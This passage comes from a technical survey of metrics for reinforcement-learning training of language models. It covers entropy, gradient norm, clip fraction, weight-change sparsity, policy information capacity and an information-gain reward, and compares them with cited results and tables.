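For whole answers, Yu and colleagues divide the entropy into three parts:

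H(answer) = h(p) + p · H(answer | correct) + (1 − p) · H(answer | incorrect).

The first part is the uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct, and the others are the variety among correct and incorrect answers. Suppose a policy has a pass rate of 0.5 and chooses evenly among 4 correct answers and among 64 incorrect ones. Its entropy is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5 bits. Two very different changes would both reduce this to about 2.9 bits:

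| | Pass rate | Correct answers in use | Incorrect answers in use | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 4 | 64 | 5.0 bits |
| Learning | 0.9 | 4 | 64 | 2.9 bits |
| Lost variety | 0.5 | 1 | 14 | 2.9 bits |

The average entropy per token also tends to fall as a model improves, because incorrect answers usually have higher entropy. Yu and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions for 12 models. The incorrect answers had higher entropy per token for all 12, and the difference was statistically significant for 10.

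One of their methods, GTPO, drove entropy per token close to zero early in training. The 7-billion-parameter model still reached 71.0% on MATH-500, up from 36.0% before training and close to GRPO's 71.8%. But its pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 89.6%, the lowest of the trained models with a reported value, so the loss of variety showed only over many attempts. Yu and colleagues also grouped correct answers by solution method and found that every trained model used a narrower mix than its starting model. They trained each model with only one random seed.

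Models can also learn without losing entropy. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than without the bonus. During training, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to 0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

Petrenko and colleagues' results for Qwen3-32B vary just as much. REPO-R and ADAPO are their own methods for controlling entropy. REPO-R raises the advantages of unlikely tokens, and ADAPO adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit during training. The entropy changes are from the starting model to the best checkpoint, and the scores are averages over three runs.

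| Method | AppWorld, entropy change | AppWorld, normal test | AIME, entropy change | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | −36% | 77% | +28% | 53% |
| GRPO | −57% | 67% | +40% | 51% |
| REPO-R | +7% | 73% | +117% | 49% |
| ADAPO | +102% | 78% | +198% | 46% |
| DAPO | +298% | 73% | +519% | 43% |

On AppWorld, the two best methods changed entropy in opposite directions. On AIME, the more entropy rose, the lower the score. (Petrenko and colleagues chose the AIME checkpoints by test score, and limited answers to 4,096 tokens.)

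They argue that entropy over the whole course of training matters more than its final value, because a checkpoint's accuracy correlates with the total entropy up to that point. But a running total grows at every step, and accuracy usually rises with training too, so the two would correlate somewhat even if entropy had no effect on accuracy.

Better evidence comes from training Qwen3-8B on AIME and then AppWorld, or the reverse. The models first trained with GRPO had lost most of their entropy, and they did much worse on the second task than those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R. This supports the idea that low entropy can make later learning harder, though the first stage may have affected the models in other ways too.

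### Gradient norm, clipping and weight change

The gradient norm is ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …). It depends on the scale and spread of the rewards and on sampling noise. On average, the squared norm is the squared length of the true gradient plus tr(Σ)/B, where Σ is again the covariance of a single rollout's contribution. If tr(Σ) is 1, B is 256 and the true gradient has length 0.02, the logged norm is about 0.066. If the true gradient were zero, the norm would still be about 0.063, and the drop would be easy to miss.

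The clip fraction is the share of tokens that are clipped. A token counts as clipped when its probability ratio is above 1 + ε_high and its advantage is positive, or below 1 − ε_low and its advantage is negative. Some software counts every ratio outside these limits, regardless of advantage. The fraction rises with the learning rate and the number of updates per batch. Von Csefalvay suggests that a fraction above 30% means updates are too aggressive and one below 1% may mean they are too small. These are rules of thumb, and the lower one doesn't apply to RLOO, which doesn't clip but was among the best methods on AppWorld.

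He also recommends checking that the average probability ratio stays near 1. But the ratio always averages 1 over fresh samples from the old policy, so its spread is more informative.

The size of the weight change is ‖δ‖, and its sparsity is the share of weights whose stored value stays the same. Both depend on the learning rate, and sparsity also depends on the number format, so an update can look sparse just because the steps were small. Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than 0.00006 doesn't show up in a checkpoint saved in BF16. Under Adam with a learning rate of 0.000001, a weight would have to move in the same direction for about 60 steps before its stored value changed, or about six steps with a learning rate ten times higher.

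### Policy information capacity

Some researchers have tried to measure information more directly. Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, define a quantity for reinforcement learning tasks in general. It is the mutual information between a policy's parameters Θ and its return R, the total reward in an episode:

I(R; Θ) = H(R) − average of H(R | θ).

The capacity is high if different parameter settings earn different returns and each setting earns about the same return every time. With a pass/fail reward, two equally likely settings with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9 give a capacity of 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. If both settings have a pass rate of 0.5, the capacity is zero, even though each verdict can provide a full bit of information about whether its own rollout was correct.

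To estimate the capacity, Furuta and colleagues draw random parameter settings from a chosen distribution, run each one for many episodes without any training, and sort the returns into bins. They then calculate the entropy of all the returns together and subtract the average entropy of the returns within each setting.

A variant, policy-optimal information capacity, replaces the return r with a yes/no variable. The probability of "yes" is exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the highest possible return and η is the value that maximizes the mutual information.

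They tested both measures on 12 control tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a simulated robot walk. For each task they used 56,000 parameter settings and 1,000 episodes per setting. The variant had a correlation of 0.81 with the average score of many reinforcement learning algorithms, compared with 0.37 for the variance of the returns. The original measure correlated less well with these scores. This may be partly due to the estimation method, which used 100,000 bins but only 1,000 episodes per setting. If returns were evenly spread random noise, the method would give an estimate of about 6.6 bits instead of the true value of zero.

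Both measures describe how easy a task is to learn, given a distribution of possible policies, not what a particular run learned. Furuta and colleagues consider the dependence on this distribution the measures' biggest limitation, and note that a measurement at the start may not apply later in training. The choice of distribution would matter even more for a language model. A model with random weights would almost never solve a problem, so the capacity would be close to zero. A useful estimate would have to sample weights near the pre-trained ones.

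### Information gain as a reward

Wang, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Think*, use an estimate of information gain as part of the reward. They divide the model's reasoning into segments and reward each one by

(J after the segment − J before it) − β · (increase in I(θ; s)).

J is the probability of reaching the correct answer, and β sets the weight of the penalty. I(θ; s) is the mutual information between the weights θ and the preceding text s. The penalty is meant to discourage the model from storing details that don't help with other problems. This follows PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds how much worse a model does on new problems than on its training problems. The bound grows with the divergence between the distributions over weights before and after training.

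Neither term is easy to calculate. The first represents the information that the weights provide about the correct answer. Wang and colleagues approximate its increase by the change in J, which takes two passes through the network and no weight update. The approximation therefore measures how much the new text helps the model reach the answer, not how much information the weights have gained about it.

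For the penalty, they compress the weights into a smaller set of numbers, assume that these follow a bell curve, and approximate the increase by

δᵀ (∇ log π ∇ log πᵀ) δ,

where δ is the change in the compressed weights and π is the probability of the segment. The matrix in the middle is a Fisher matrix estimated from one sample. The expression equals (δᵀ∇ log π)², which is approximately the squared change in the segment's log-probability. That is twice the k2 estimate of the step divergence, so the penalty is no better as a measure of information.

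As a training method, it did well. Wang and colleagues tested it on two models with 1.5 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | GRPO | Learning to Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 49.2% |

The models also needed about half as many tokens as those trained with GRPO. Removing the penalty reduced performance, and so did replacing the first term with a task-specific reward model. These results show that the reward is useful for training, but not whether its bit count is correct.

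### The measures compared

In this table, a measure responds to the reward's content if replacing the real reward with a coin toss would change the measure's value. The learning-rate column assumes that the starting policy, rollouts and rewards stay the same as the learning rate changes.

| Measure | What it needs | Responds to the reward's content? | Can learning rate alone change it? | Tracks ability on unseen problems? |
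|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per reward | Pass rate and the checker's error rate | Yes, but h(p) alone does not | No | No |
| Step divergence | Log-probabilities before and after an update | Partly, and hardly at all when noise dominates | Yes, roughly with its square | No |
| Distance from the start | Log-probabilities under the starting and current policies | Partly, because consistent rewards make steps add up | Yes | No, though it can help to predict forgetting |
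| Training reward | Rewards from the batch | Yes | Yes, from the next batch on | Only if the reward is sound and the policy isn't overfitting |
| Held-out reward | New problems and a reliable checker | Usually, though random rewards have sometimes raised it | Yes, by changing what the policy learns | Yes, for similar problems |
| Policy entropy | Next-token probabilities | Partly, through which tokens succeed | Yes | No, the relationship varies by task |
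| Gradient norm | The gradient | Weakly when noise dominates | Not on the current batch | No |
| Clip fraction | Old and new log-probabilities | Weakly | Yes, with several updates per batch | No |
| Size or sparsity of weight change | Weights before and after | Weakly | Yes | No |
| Policy information capacity | Many untrained policies and many episodes | Yes | No | No, it describes the task |
| Learning to Think reward | Correct answers, gradients and compressed weights | The first term does, the penalty hardly does | Yes, through the penalty | Untested as a measure |
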